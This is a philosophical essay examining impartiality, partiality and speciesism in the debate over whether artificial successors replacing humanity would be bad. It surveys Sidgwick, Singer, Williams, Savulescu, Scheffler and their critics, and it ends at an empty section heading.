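# Impartiality, partiality and speciesism in the debate over AI successors

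## Sidgwick's impartial standpoint and Singer's charge of speciesism

If AI systems could one day live better lives than humans, would it be bad for them to replace us? Philosophers approach this question mostly with older ideas about how much extra weight, if any, people may give to those who are close to them or like them.

In this debate, successor AI means artificial beings that would take humanity's place, whether or not humans survive alongside them. Replacement is the narrower case in which successor AI exists and biological humans no longer do. A being has moral status if its interests count morally for its own sake. Impartiality means giving equal weight to equal interests, whoever has them. Partiality means giving extra weight to some beings because of their relation to oneself, such as belonging to the same family, nation or species. A fully impartial person cannot object to replacement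 simply because the beings who disappear are human, and would need some other ground, such as a loss of happiness.

### Sidgwick's principle

The English philosopher Henry Sidgwick gave the best-known statement of the impartial view in *Methods of Ethics* (1874, seventh edition 1907). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Henry Sidgwick* (2004) describes the book as the culmination of classical utilitarianism, the tradition of Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill in which the basic moral requirement is to produce the greatest happiness.

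Sidgwick looked for moral principles that a person can see to be true by reflection alone, as one sees that equals added to equals give equal wholes. Most everyday rules failed this test. He thought that keeping promises may well be right, for example, but that the rule needs an independent justification. He found self-evident principles of justice, prudence and benevolence.

Sidgwick's principle of justice rules out treating someone in a way that would be wrong if the roles were reversed, unless a difference between the two people's natures or circumstances gives a reasonable ground for it. He admitted that this settles few cases. It mainly puts the burden of proof on the person who wants to treat others differently. His principle of prudence is that people should care equally about all parts of their own lives, so they should not prefer a smaller good now to a greater good later merely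 because the smaller one comes sooner.

Sidgwick's principle of benevolence applies the reasoning of prudence to many lives. A person's good on the whole combines the goods of different moments, and no moment counts for more merely because it is the present one. Universal good likewise combines the goods of all individual "human---or sentient---existences", and Sidgwick held that no individual's good counts for more than the equal good of another "from the point of view (if I may say so) of the Universe". He added a second intuition, that a rational being ought to aim at good generally and not just at one part of it. From these he deduced that each person must give anyone else's good as much weight as their own, except where the other good is smaller, or harder to know or to bring about.

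That exception allows much ordinary partiality. Sidgwick thought that people should in practice look after mainly a limited number of others, roughly in proportion to how closely they are connected, because this best promotes the universal good. On this account, partiality is a division of labour, justified only as long as it serves that end.

Sidgwick could not extend the argument to everyone. Egoists, who take their own greatest happiness as the only rational end, have to accept it only if they grant that this happiness is part of universal good, and they can decline to do so. Sidgwick thought the distinction between one individual and another "real and fundamental", and he saw no way to prove that it should not shape a person's ultimate aims. He held that even someone who finds benevolence self-evident may still think it irrational to sacrifice their own happiness. A God who rewarded benevolence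 would reconcile it with self-interest, but without such a guarantee the conflict remained. Philosophers call this conflict the dualism of practical reason. It matters to the debate over replacement because it leaves at least one kind of partiality with a claim to be reasonable, and a defender of humanity may hope to extend that claim from the self to the species.

### The greatest of conceivable crimes

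Sidgwick followed Bentham and Mill in counting every being that can feel pleasure or pain, not only humans, and called it "arbitrary and unreasonable" to leave out the pleasure of any sentient being. He also held that when someone lives makes no difference, except that later effects are more uncertain.

Sidgwick also asked whether people who can influence how many others will exist should aim for the highest average happiness or the largest total, a question he believed many utilitarians had overlooked. He assumed that human life on average contains more pleasure than pain, and he chose the total, which is the number of people multiplied by their average happiness. On this view, a hypothetical population of twenty billion with an average happiness of 3 units (60 billion in total) would be better than one of ten billion with an average of 5 (50 billion).

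Sidgwick made his remark about extinction while discussing celibacy, his example of conduct that is harmless in one person but disastrous if everyone adopts it. He wrote that a universal refusal to have children would be, for a utilitarian, "the greatest of conceivable crimes", because of the commonly accepted belief that human happiness is superior to that of other animals.

Sidgwick's reason therefore concerns happiness, and humans matter to it because they are supposed to have the best kind or the most of it. Derek Parfit, in a passage reproduced on the quotation site Quotewise, likewise located the badness of the crime in "the vast reduction of the possible sum of happiness". Sidgwick does write, in his summary of an early chapter, that nothing is ultimately good except some mode of human existence, which gives some support to a more human-centred reading. But his definition of utilitarianism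 includes all sentient beings, which fits the happiness reading better.

The difference hardly mattered in 1874, when the only alternative to humans was other animals, but it matters a great deal with successor AI. If the crime lies in lost happiness, artificial beings who were happy enough would make up for the loss, and Sidgwick's reasoning might even favor replacing humans with happier ones. Sidgwick did not consider such a case. This argument also depends on adding up happiness across whoever exists, which critics reject. In *Utilitarianism*, the economist John Quiggin (2026) traces three errors in modern utilitarian thought, including the total view of population, to a few pages of Sidgwick. A utilitarian who gives up that view can no longer use the simple argument that more happy beings, human or artificial, always make a better world.

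### An evolutionary defence of impartiality

In *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason* (2012), Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer tried to resolve Sidgwick's dualism in favour of impartiality. Their argument, which they revised for their 2014 book *The Point of View of the Universe*, responds to a challenge from the philosopher Sharon Street. Street argued that if natural selection shaped our moral beliefs, it would be a remarkable coincidence for them to match an objective moral truth, since selection favours beliefs that aid survival and reproduction, whether or not they are true.

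De Lazari-Radek and Singer accepted this for only some beliefs. Selection readily explains why people favour themselves and their kin, because ancestors who did so left more descendants, but it does not readily explain the belief that a stranger's good matters as much as one's own. They attributed that belief to reason, a general capacity that evolved because it is useful but also lets people grasp truths with no survival value. If they are right, evolution undermines the intuitive support for egoism and for favouring one's own, but not the case for universal benevolence.

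Guy Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, objected that the argument discredits too much. Universal benevolence requires people to weigh everyone's good equally, but it contains no account of what is good for anyone, so it depends on further beliefs, such as that pain is bad. Few beliefs have a more obvious evolutionary explanation. Kahane cites Street's example of a creature that enjoyed the feeling of its bones breaking, which would have left very few descendants. If an evolutionary origin discredits partiality, it also discredits the belief that pain is bad, and universal benevolence is left with no good to weigh. If that belief survives because it still seems true on careful reflection, partialists can defend their own convictions in the same way.

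De Lazari-Radek and Singer need to show that partial beliefs are less justified than belief in universal benevolence, and the objection removes a way of doing so. It does not count directly against universal benevolence. Another problem is that their evolutionary explanation concerns favour towards oneself and one's relatives, so loyalty to humanity as a whole would need a separate explanation.

Roger Crisp (2025), in an article also called *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, takes a middle position. He argues that strict egoism is at least as hard to explain by evolution as strict impartiality, because selection should favour a mixture of self-concern and care for kin. Yet Crisp, who defended something like Sidgwick's dualism in 2006, now has doubts about the rationality of self-interest. He imagines one planet whose inhabitants sacrifice value for no reason and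 another whose inhabitants place no weight on which person is themselves, and he finds the first group's rationality more doubtful.

### Singer on animals

Singer had argued for impartiality across species long before this exchange. In *All Animals Are Equal* (1974), he began with the movements against racism and sexism and asked what principle lies behind them. He argued that the demand for equality cannot depend on humans being alike, because they differ in intelligence, strength and many other ways. He took the demand to be a principle about how people ought to weigh interests, which he called equal consideration of interests. *Animal Ethics (Singer)* (2010), a teaching text, quotes his later definition, that we should give equal weight to "the like interests of all those affected by our actions".

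Singer used this principle to explain what is wrong with racism and sexism. Racists give less weight to some people's interests because of their race, and this is wrong whatever research finds about average ability. A less intelligent person's pain counts as much as a clever person's. Singer then applied the same reasoning to species. In a passage reprinted in *Animal equality and speciesism*, he wrote that if higher intelligence does not entitle one human to use another, it is hard to see how it could entitle humans to exploit other animals.

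Singer holds that a being has interests to weigh only if it can suffer or feel enjoyment. He took this criterion from Bentham, who asked in 1789 whether animals can suffer rather than whether they can reason or talk. *Speciesism* means giving a being's interests more or less weight merely because of its species, and Singer regards it as a prejudice of the same kind as racism.

The most common reply to the charge of speciesism is that humans have something special, such as reason or language. Singer answered that some humans lack these abilities, an argument philosophers call the argument from marginal cases. *Study Guide Peter Singer's Animal Liberation* traces it back to Bentham's remark that a grown horse or dog is more rational than a newborn baby. Anyone who bases full moral status on reason must either deny that status to infants and to people with severe, permanent brain damage, or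 look for a lower standard, which many animals will also meet. Some people appeal to an infant's potential to become rational. Singer replied that an egg and sperm considered together have the same potential, and that the appeal does not help in the case of irreversible brain damage. He also argued that experimenters who would use an animal but not a human at the same mental level are showing a bias towards their own species.

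This argument works against people who think some capacity explains humans' special status. It has less force against someone who says that being human is itself the reason, a position Bernard Williams later defended.

Equal consideration does not require equal treatment, since beings with different interests need different things. A pig, for example, has no interest in voting. Equal consideration also does not imply that all lives have equal value. *Peter Singer*, a set of university teaching notes, points out that interests with the same name may not be the same interest. A mouse and a normal adult human both have an interest in staying alive, but the human may lose plans, relationships and expectations that the mouse never had. A person can therefore save the human first without speciesism, provided that the reason is what each would lose.

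### Machines without a relevant difference

Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, applied this style of reasoning to AI. They had in mind possible systems that resemble humans both intellectually and emotionally, with a capacity for joy and suffering. Their main argument has two premises:

1. If one being deserves a certain degree of moral consideration and another does not, there must be some relevant difference between them that grounds the difference in moral status.
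2. There are possible AIs that do not differ from humans in any such respect.

It follows that some possible AIs deserve about as much moral consideration as humans do. The first premise closely resembles Sidgwick's principle of justice and places the burden of proof in the same way, so anyone who gives humans more consideration has to name the difference that justifies it.

Schwitzgebel and Garza propose that only psychological and social properties can be morally relevant, and that the material of a body or brain matters only through its effects on those properties. In their supporting thought experiment, a surgeon replaces a small part of a person's brain with an artificial part that contributes identically to the person's psychology. The replacement should not reduce the person's rights. If the surgeon could repeat this until nothing biological remained, the result would be a wholly artificial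 being with the same rights as before.

Critics of Schwitzgebel and Garza can attack the second premise by arguing that machines must lack consciousness, free will or insight. Schwitzgebel and Garza reply that the best-known arguments for this concern particular kinds of machine, and none rules out every possible artificial being. Another objection is that people could copy an AI or restore it from a backup, which would make its destruction less serious. Schwitzgebel and Garza accept that copying might change what we owe to such a system, but they note that some possible AIs would be as unique and fragile as humans. Their argument concerns only what is possible, so it establishes nothing about any existing system.

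Schwitzgebel and Garza also leave room for partiality. They count relationships such as parenthood, citizenship and membership of a community among the social properties that might matter, but do not specify which ones do. Someone could try to add shared humanity to the list, but they conclude that being non-human would not appreciably reduce our duties to these AIs. They think creators would probably owe the AIs more than they owe human strangers, much as parents have special duties to their children.

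### When small interests add up

Equal status for AI does not by itself tell anyone to prefer AI to humans. That conclusion needs a further step, which is to add interests together across individuals. Schwitzgebel and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong (2025), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, a review of three books on animal and machine minds, show how far the addition can go. They start with an ethical premise and a scientific one:

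- The moral concern we owe a being is proportional to its capacity for conscious states such as pleasure and pain.
- Many insects have at least one millionth of the average human's capacity for such states.

There are about 10<sup>19</sup> insects. If an insect's capacity is one millionth of a human's, they are equivalent to ten trillion humans. With about eight billion people alive, insect interests would outweigh human interests by roughly 1,250 to 1. Doubt about whether insects feel anything does not reverse the result. If the chance that they do is only 10 per cent, the ratio is still about 125 to 1. The review illustrates this with a citizens' panel that represents each species by its numbers and likely sentience, on which insects would have about a hundred delegates for every one representing humans. For the interests of insects and humans to weigh the same, an insect's capacity would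 have to be less than a billionth of a human's.

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong say that classical utilitarians commonly accept the ethical premise, and they call the scientific premise "not unreasonable". In their review, they neither endorse nor reject the conclusion, which demotes humanity. A reader can accept the premises and the conclusion, or find the conclusion absurd and reject a premise.

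The reviewers do question the argument's premises. The philosopher Jonathan Birch treats behaviour that weighs risks against rewards as a sign of sentience, as when hermit crabs put up with stronger electric shocks to keep a better shell. The reviewers answer that such weighing might happen without consciousness, as it does in a chess program. They add that even if every insect is sentient, harming a billion of them is not necessarily worse than harming one human, because the degree and nature of their experience also matter.

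The reviewers examine four ethical premises that the philosopher Jeff Sebo treats as having a real chance of being true: insects and AI systems have moral status, every being with moral status has an equal stake in life, welfare adds up across individuals, and equal interests count equally whatever a being's species, material, place or time. Together, these premises imply that two ants outweigh one human stranger, a more extreme result than the arithmetic above. The reviewers point out that each premise could have a real chance of being true even if the combination does not. Sebo accepts that special relationships, and the greater ease of helping those nearby, can justify some priority for humans.

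Appealing to superior human capacities avoids the insect result but raises a different difficulty with AI. If rationality, emotional depth and social life place human interests above those of ants, artificial beings with more of each might stand above humans for the same reason. The review calls it "suspiciously self-serving" to hold that humans sit just above the last threshold that matters. In a 2023 article discussed in the review, Sebo accepts the implication for the long run. He expects the best future population to consist either of many more, much smaller beings, such as insects or small AI programs, or of a few much larger ones, such as massive AI systems. He gives practical reasons for keeping humans alive in the meantime, including that they might settle the galaxy and make room for far more happy beings than Earth can hold.

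## Bernard Williams's defence of loyalty to humanity, and the replies

The English philosopher Bernard Williams (1929–2003) spent much of his career defending people's attachments to their own projects and families against utilitarian demands, and late in life he extended this defence to humanity as a whole. He thought ethics should not start from adding up interests impartially, an approach that can lead people, as it does Sebo, to expect the best future to consist mostly of nonhuman beings.

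### Integrity and one thought too many

In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), Williams imagined a traveller, Jim, who finds a captain about to shoot twenty villagers. The captain offers to free the rest if Jim shoots one of them himself. A utilitarian would say that Jim should obviously shoot. Williams thought this was probably the right answer but denied that it was obvious, because the utilitarian calculation gives no weight to the fact that Jim would be the killer. People build their lives around commitments, and utilitarianism requires them to abandon these whenever doing so would produce a better overall outcome, even if that is true only because of what other people have decided to do. Williams thought this would alienate people from their own convictions and attack their integrity, so his argument is known as the integrity objection.

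In a 1976 essay, Williams discussed a man who can rescue only one of two people in danger, one of whom is his wife. He thought the man should simply save her. If the man also needs to reason that morality permits husbands to save their wives in such situations, he has "one thought too many".

In 1982 Williams criticised Sidgwick's defence of ordinary loyalties as useful means to the universal good. He argued that these loyalties are useful only if people value their friends and families for their own sake. Sidgwickians would have to do that sincerely while regarding the same attachments as means when they reflected on them. Williams doubted that anyone could stably combine the two attitudes. Sidgwick had considered leaving the theory to an enlightened few, an arrangement Williams compared to colonial government.

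Sidgwick's standpoint, which gives everyone's good equal weight, differs from what the American philosopher Thomas Nagel called "the view from nowhere" in his 1986 book of that title. Nagel meant the objective picture that people approach as they step back from their own particular position. He held that some reasons for action remain tied to the person who has them, even after that person steps back. A person can therefore accept Nagel's view without giving everyone's good equal weight in every decision.

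In *A Human-centric Framework for Debating the Ethics of AI Consciousness Under Uncertainty*, Zhou, Dai and colleagues (2025) use Nagel's phrase to argue that ethics cannot leave the human perspective, so only humans can decide the status of AI. They also assume, as a separate starting point, that human interests should come first in genuine conflicts with AI. This does not follow from the first claim, because humans could decide, from their own perspective, that another being's interests count equally.

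### Humans matter to humans

Williams's posthumous *The Human Prejudice* (2006) begins with Renaissance thinkers, who disagreed about whether humans were splendid or wretched but nearly all assumed that humans had some definite importance in the scheme of things. Williams finds the same assumption in Bertrand Russell, who dwelt on how tiny and short-lived humanity is in a vast universe. Calling humans cosmically insignificant still measures them on a cosmic scale. Williams thinks there is no such scale, so human activities can't be significant or insignificant by that measure.

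According to Williams, people who favour humans need only believe that humans are more important *to us*, not that humans are more important absolutely.

Critics may still object that a preference without a reason is just a prejudice, since "she's one of us" is also what a racist might say. Williams answers that racists and sexists have rarely treated race or sex as a reason in itself. At first they just discriminated, and when someone demanded a justification, they claimed that black people or women were intellectually or morally weak. These false rationalisations helped to keep the discrimination going.

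Williams thinks that "it's a human being" works as a reason on its own. When rescuers hear that there are human beings in a burning building, they mobilise at once, without asking about the victims' abilities. Humans do have language, culture and technology that other animals lack, but Williams cannot see how these explain why people eat some animals and not one another. One would have to say that it is simply better for culture and technology to flourish than for other species to do the remarkable things they do. That would again mean ranking species by their importance to the universe, and humans might not come first in that ranking, since Williams considers the spread and diversity of insects as spectacular as anything in evolution.

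Williams admits that favouring humans could still be a prejudice despite this difference from racism. A critic could answer that the difference only shows how deep the prejudice is.

Williams then turns the demand for justification on Singer, who gives special weight to persons, meaning beings with such properties as self-awareness, rationality and autonomy. Why should these properties matter morally if being human does not? If the answer is that we value them, we also value being human. If the answer is that the universe is simply better for containing them, Singer is relying on cosmic importance. (Singer's own answer is that persons can suffer in special ways, which is why Williams goes on to examine the utilitarian concern with suffering.)

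*Bernard Williams, The "Human Prejudice" ("privilege")*, a set of university teaching notes, makes the good objection that Williams's opponents can speak from the human point of view too. A person who judges that humans are not more important than other animals is still a human making a judgement, and needs no cosmic scale of importance to make it. Singer himself does not take Sidgwick's phrase "the point of view of the universe" literally. According to a 2010 review in The New York Review of Books, he treats it as a metaphor for the human capacity for equal concern. The objection weakens Williams's conclusion. He can still say that concern for humanity and concern for persons rest on the same kind of foundation, but this gives someone who has only the second concern no reason to adopt the first.

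### The Ideal Observer

Many utilitarians explain impartiality with an imaginary figure called the Ideal Observer, who knows everything and favours nobody. In the simplest version, which Williams discusses, the observer takes on all the suffering in the world equally and wants as little of it as possible. Ordinary people care more about suffering that is close to them, and the model is supposed to correct this bias.

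Williams first asks how the observer's preferences should guide human action. Much animal suffering comes from other animals, so the observer would seem to want humans to police nature. Williams finds something "altogether crazy" about this, and regards the usual utilitarian excuses for leaving nature alone, such as that we have better uses for our time, as rationalisations. But some of his opponents accept part of the conclusion. In a 2010 newspaper essay, the philosopher Jeff McMahan was inclined to say that we have reason to desire the extinction of all carnivorous species. Singer sees no sufficient reason to reintroduce predators for their own sake if prey animals will suffer more.

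Williams's deeper objection is that if every creature's pain were as vivid to us as our own, even for a few seconds, the experience would be an unendurable nightmare. He thinks anyone who really acted on it would annihilate the planet, and any other planet with similar suffering. He calls our inability to care equally about all suffering a condition of our sanity. He concludes that the model has things "entirely inside out". Compassion for strangers and animals is already a human disposition, as the word "humane" suggests, and people can extend it without an outside authority.

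Singer and the Oxford bioethicist Julian Savulescu both replied that this argument works only against negative utilitarianism, the view that we should minimise suffering and need not promote happiness. An observer who also felt the world's pleasures would want to destroy the world only if its suffering outweighed them. In *A Sensible Speciesism?*, Grau (2016) defends Williams by arguing that a being at all like us would be in such torment that sharing the pleasures would be little consolation. He compares this to the scene in *The Brothers Karamazov* in which Alyosha refuses to create a happy world if doing so requires torturing one child.

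Grau's defence depends on the observer having something like a human mind. A utilitarian can drop the imaginary observer but keep the rule that equal interests count equally, which does not require anyone to feel everyone's pain. Williams's argument is therefore much stronger against the observer model than against impartiality.

### Which side are you on?

So far Williams has considered only animals, which cannot argue back or ask for justifications, but he ends with visitors from space who can. If they came to destroy or eat us, he thinks we would simply defend ourselves. He is more interested in harder cases, such as visitors who are benevolent but so disgusting that living with them would be difficult.

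In Williams's main case, the aliens are benevolent, reasonable and tolerable to look at. They have run peaceful societies more successfully than humans, and have learned that too much cultural independence or attachment to one's own species leads to instability. They therefore propose to painlessly rid humans of their prejudices and some of their cultural peculiarities. Williams expects humanity to split into collaborators and resisters, with the utilitarians among the collaborators. The resisters would organise under a slogan such as "Defend humanity".

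Williams mainly concludes that people could understand the resisters' slogan as an ethical appeal. The resisters would be invoking loyalty to their species, much as a Basque separatist invokes loyalty to the Basques. Williams thinks we already use this concept whenever we give someone special consideration for being human. We seldom have to spell it out, because no other creature on Earth can appeal to its own species in the same way.

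The example shows that species loyalty is a coherent ethical idea, but not that it is justified or how much it may demand, and Williams does not claim otherwise. He notes that many people oppose group loyalty on principle, and that lies and violence often accompany it. He also thinks that opponents of speciesism are often right about particular ways humans treat animals.

The collaborators might appeal to principles that hold for any rational being. Williams replies that such principles need not settle how humans and aliens should live together, and might imply only that they should keep their distance. But if they must live together, and the shared principles make no allowance for human peculiarities, then the collaborators are right, and Williams asks where they could stop. The fair-minded aliens might conclude that humans are beyond reform and that this part of the universe will not improve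 until we are gone. A collaborator reluctant to agree could not rule out that this reluctance was one more self-serving prejudice. Williams writes that the only question that then seems to be left is "Which side are you on?"

### Singer sides with the aliens

In his published reply (2009), which Grau quotes, Singer accepts the conclusion that Williams hoped would put people off. Singer thought it far-fetched that a fair and well-informed judge could ever find no alternative to removing humanity. But if that were the case, he wrote, we should reject the instinct to stand by our tribe or species and instead join "the side that does what is right".

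The economist Tyler Cowen put the case to Singer again in Conversations with Tyler's *Peter Singer on Utilitarianism, Influence, and Controversial Ideas* (2023). Singer said he would side with aliens who were wiser than us and gave full weight to human interests, if their calculations were right. Cowen then supposed that the aliens were not necessarily wise, only happier and less stressed, and would do better with the Earth than we do. Singer still sided with them, because their interests would coincide with the general good. He said he might not know what to do if there were no common measure of human and alien happiness. He rejected the comparison with supporting a football team, since here "there's everything at stake".

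Singer's answer is consistent, but it depends on knowing that the calculation is correct. In the same interview he recommended following generally accepted rules when people cannot be confident about the outcome. A utilitarian who followed this advice might well resist real aliens, since humans would have little way of checking the aliens' calculation. But this would be a reason for caution, and it would disappear if humans could check the calculation.

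### Savulescu's criticisms and the defence of Williams

Grau also answers the longest critique of Williams, a 2009 essay by Savulescu about what humans would owe to radically enhanced beings. Savulescu argues that racists could treat race as a basic reason, just as Williams treats humanity, and that they usually offered rationalisations only by historical accident. Grau replies that Williams was describing how these attitudes have actually worked. This is a fair reading, but on this reading the difference between racism and loyalty to humans cannot by itself vindicate that loyalty.

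Another criticism is that species membership is arbitrary because it is only a matter of things like genetic structure or the ability to interbreed. Savulescu imagines discovering that half of the human population is made of silicon. He thinks we would not be much bothered, which suggests that species does not matter to us. Grau replies that Williams has in mind the everyday idea of a human being, which is older than genetics, and that we would still count our silicon neighbours as human. This reply answers the criticism but makes Williams's view harder to use against AI. If silicon people can be human in the sense that matters, some artificial successors might also be human, and loyalty to humanity would then include them.

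Savulescu and Williams also disagree about what a reason is. For Savulescu, the badness of pain gives people a reason to relieve it, whatever they care about. Williams held that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead them to it from motivations they already have. Savulescu objects that, on this view, parents who do not care about their children have no reason to. Grau points out that Williams counted loyalties and emotional dispositions among a person's motivations and gave imagination a large role in deliberation, so indifferent parents might still reason their way to caring. He adds that even if reasons can exist independently of what we care about, that would not settle the original dispute, because there could be such a reason to care about humanity.

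Savulescu says humans could resist the aliens out of self-interest. Grau objects that this changes the subject, since Williams asked whether an impartial *morality* could justify resistance. Elsewhere Savulescu comes close to Singer's view when he writes that we might have reason to create "vastly superior lives" instead of continuing the human line.

Patrone's *In Defense of the 'Human Prejudice'* (2013) also defends Williams against Savulescu. She argues that Williams seems misguided to supporters of human enhancement partly because many of them think about ethics only in terms of rights, duties, benefits and harms, while he also considers what it means to be human. She concludes only that there is "nothing obviously wrong" with being a speciesist. This removes the suspicion that Williams has made a simple mistake, but someone who does not feel loyalty to humanity could accept it without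 coming to feel that loyalty.

### A stronger case for partiality

Savulescu later helped to build a better argument for the position he had attacked. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016), in *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, were looking for the best case against radical changes to human nature, although they doubted that it would succeed. They began by testing Williams's burning building. If the humans inside were permanently unconscious, rescuers would feel far less need to mobilise every resource, which suggests that the original example is mostly about persons. They then described two choices:

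- A permanently unconscious human is in one room and a benevolent extraterrestrial person is in another. They think we should save the extraterrestrial.
- A human person is in one room and an extraterrestrial person is in the other. Here they find it plausible that we may choose the human.

The second choice leaves room for partiality, but a defender still has to explain why favouring humans is acceptable when favouring one's own race is not. Pugh and colleagues answer that partiality requires a valuable relationship, which biology alone does not create. But humans share a long history in which they, and no other species, developed the capacities that make them persons.

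Their second article, *Bio-Conservatism, Partiality, and The Human Nature Objection to Enhancement* (2016), develops the idea using Thomas Hurka's account of national loyalty. Hurka holds that a shared history justifies partiality only if it has produced something good. Former SS soldiers share a history, but it gives them no right to favour one another. Humanity has done much evil, but it has also produced science, art and a great deal of welfare, and the three authors think it plausible that the good outweighs the bad.

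In the chapter, this partiality provides "only very weak reasons", which apply after we have met our duties to all persons, human or not. The article takes a stronger position. If we had to choose between saving humanity and saving an alien civilisation of greater objective value, the authors think we could permissibly save humanity, "at least up to a point", just as people may put their families first. They do not say where that point lies. The difference between the two versions matters because a reason that only breaks ties would not justify favouring humanity over successors whose lives were clearly better.

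Partiality has more influence over which beings we create. The article argues that nobody is harmed by not being brought into existence, so not creating someone does not sacrifice one group to another. A weak preference for our own kind could then be enough to justify refusing to replace humans with superior "post-humans", even when replacing them would be better from an impartial standpoint.

They also set limits on the argument from partiality. Partiality cannot rule out enhancements, such as longer lives, that preserve what we value about being human, and the need to protect persons can override it. For example, if technology allowed a few people to destroy everyone, that danger might justify using biotechnology to make people more moral. And a series of small changes could transform humanity completely without breaking the continuity that partiality depends on, so the argument counts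 only against sudden and radical change.

### Aliens arrive, but people make AI

The aliens in Williams's story already exist and arrive uninvited, whereas successor AI would exist only because people decided to make it. This difference helps the defender of humanity. Humans who resist the aliens deny something to beings who already have interests, but if they decide not to build successors, they set aside nobody's interests.

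A utilitarian who wants the largest total of happiness would not accept this distinction, since happiness that never exists is still missing from the total. But someone can reject that view of population without favouring any species. So before the successors exist, much of the disagreement is about whether failing to create happy beings is a loss, and less of it is about speciesism. Singer's position also requires that the successors be able to feel. In the 2023 interview he agreed with Cowen that the large language models of the time were not sentient. A world left to machines without feelings would contain no happiness to make up for the loss of ours.

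Once people had made artificial persons, the situation would be more like the one Williams described. The AIs would have interests, and they might argue for themselves, which animals cannot do. On the account in the 2016 chapter, humans could then favour their own side only after meeting their duties to the AIs. Those duties might be greater than any we would have towards aliens, if Schwitzgebel and Garza are right that creators owe their creations more than they owe strangers. Loyalty to humanity is therefore a stronger reason for not making successors than for mistreating or destroying them afterwards.

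AI also has a closer connection to human history than aliens would. Engineers train language models on human writing, so artificial successors might inherit much of our culture, though they would not share our biological past. It is unclear whether this makes them part of the history that grounds partiality. By contrast, the online essay *why i am not a successionist* compares AI successors to llamas that chimpanzees raised for meat, and that then became clever and good and peacefully replaced the chimpanzees. It argues that human evolution from earlier apes was a different kind of process from being replaced by one's livestock.

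## Samuel Scheffler on humanity's continuation, and whether AI could provide it

Whereas Bernard Williams defended loyalty to humanity in conflicts with other beings, the American philosopher Samuel Scheffler asked why it matters to people now alive that humanity should continue after they die. He gave his answer in *The Afterlife* (2012), two lectures published the following year in the book *Death and the Afterlife*. His subject is the collective afterlife, meaning the continued life of other people after one's own death, though he does not believe that anyone survives death.

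### The asteroid and the last generation

In Scheffler's first thought experiment, you will live a normal lifespan but know that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after your death. Scheffler thinks few people would be indifferent, which suggests that people care about more than their own experiences. He also thinks few would try to calculate whether the destruction was good on balance, although it would end torture and oppression as well as love and joy. Their concern for the future therefore does not seem to be just a wish for the best overall outcome.

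Scheffler then asks which activities would still seem worthwhile. A cure for cancer may be decades away, and it would be valuable mainly for the people it helped over a long period. Researchers work towards a cure that may arrive after their deaths, but they would have much less reason to do so if nobody would be left to benefit. The same applies to much science, political activism and construction.

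The asteroid would also kill everyone you love who was still alive a month after your death, which would be horrifying in itself. To remove this factor, Scheffler turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men* (1992), in which no baby has been born for more than twenty-five years. Everyone alive can still live a full life, and the only loss is of later generations, who are not identifiable individuals. James describes widespread apathy and despair, and Scheffler finds the core of this plausible. His *afterlife conjecture* is that people in such a world would lose confidence in the value of many activities, see less reason to pursue them and become emotionally detached from them.

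Everyone now alive will die fairly soon, but world leaders don't treat this as a crisis. The infertile world differs only in that no new people are born, yet its inhabitants would regard this as a catastrophe. Scheffler concludes that, in some respects, the existence of future strangers matters more to us than our own survival. He thinks the last generation would despair even if caregiver robots guaranteed their comfort, so their distress would not simply be fear of an old age with nobody to look after them. Machines that only looked after the last humans would therefore not provide what he thinks those humans would miss.

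Scheffler admits that the conjecture is speculative and allows exceptions: relief from severe pain would matter as much as ever, and friendship would probably keep much of its importance. The philosopher Susan Wolf thinks he concedes too much to despair. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she accepts that people would be shocked at first but argues that they should "snap out of it" and go on creating beauty, gaining wisdom and helping one another. Her objection is about how people ought to react, whereas the conjecture is about how they would. Her objection is stronger for activities that are rewarding in themselves than for cancer research, which would lose most of its point. Scheffler is unsure about cases in between. A historian who lost interest in Bulgarian military history might be making a mistake, or might have discovered that the work's value depended on its place in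 an ongoing human history.

### Valuing something and wanting it to last

Scheffler distinguishes valuing something from believing it is valuable. Most people believe many traditions are valuable without valuing them personally. Someone who values a tradition is also emotionally vulnerable to what happens to it and sees its needs as reasons for action. Scheffler thinks valuing something is almost by definition connected with wanting it to last. It would be hard to believe someone who claimed to value choral singing but did not mind whether it continued after next year.

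Death prevents people from looking after what they value, so they rely on others to do it, through wills, institutions and traditions. They also take comfort in imagining a future in which they would still feel at home. Scheffler calls this a "personalized" relation to the future, and says it makes the future seem more like a party one had to leave early than a gathering of strangers.

Scheffler (2018), in *Why Worry About Future Generations?*, builds on this account. He argues that some of our strongest reasons for caring about humanity's future come from our existing attachments and not from a duty to promote the good. The Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves describes four kinds of reason in her review of the book:

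- Reasons of interest: many of our activities are more valuable if humanity survives.
- Reasons of love: many people love humanity and would be distressed by its destruction.
- Reasons of valuation: extinction would also end other things we value, such as singing, friendship and jokes.
- Reasons of reciprocity: later generations depend on us, and the value of our lives depends partly on them.

Greaves contrasts Scheffler's account with a broadly utilitarian one. If there will be at least 10<sup>16</sup> future people, raising the chance of imminent extinction by 0.00001 per cent means a billion fewer lives in expectation, which she compares to wiping out a tenth of the world's population. In this calculation, equally happy beings of another kind would count just as much. Scheffler's reasons instead concern particular things that people already value. He compares his view with the philosopher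 G. A. Cohen's, that we have some reason to keep a valuable thing even when we could replace it with something better. If the existing thing is worth 5 units and its replacement 10, a utilitarian sees only a gain of 5, while Cohen also sees a loss to regret. On this view, a happier civilisation would not automatically make up for the end of ours.

Greaves doubts that Scheffler has found a real alternative to the utilitarian account. If reasons of interest are self-interested, she finds it "somewhat grotesque" to dwell on them when the happiness of quadrillions of people is at stake, though Scheffler rejects that reading. Reasons of love and valuation may only describe the fact that we care. If they are moral reasons, she thinks they ultimately rest on the fact that future lives matter, which brings back the utilitarian account. A defender of Scheffler can resist this last step, because attachment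 seems to give reasons that welfare does not explain. Parents, for example, do not love their child in proportion to the child's future happiness. But Greaves is right that these reasons carry little weight for someone who feels no attachment to humanity.

### Is value a Ponzi scheme?

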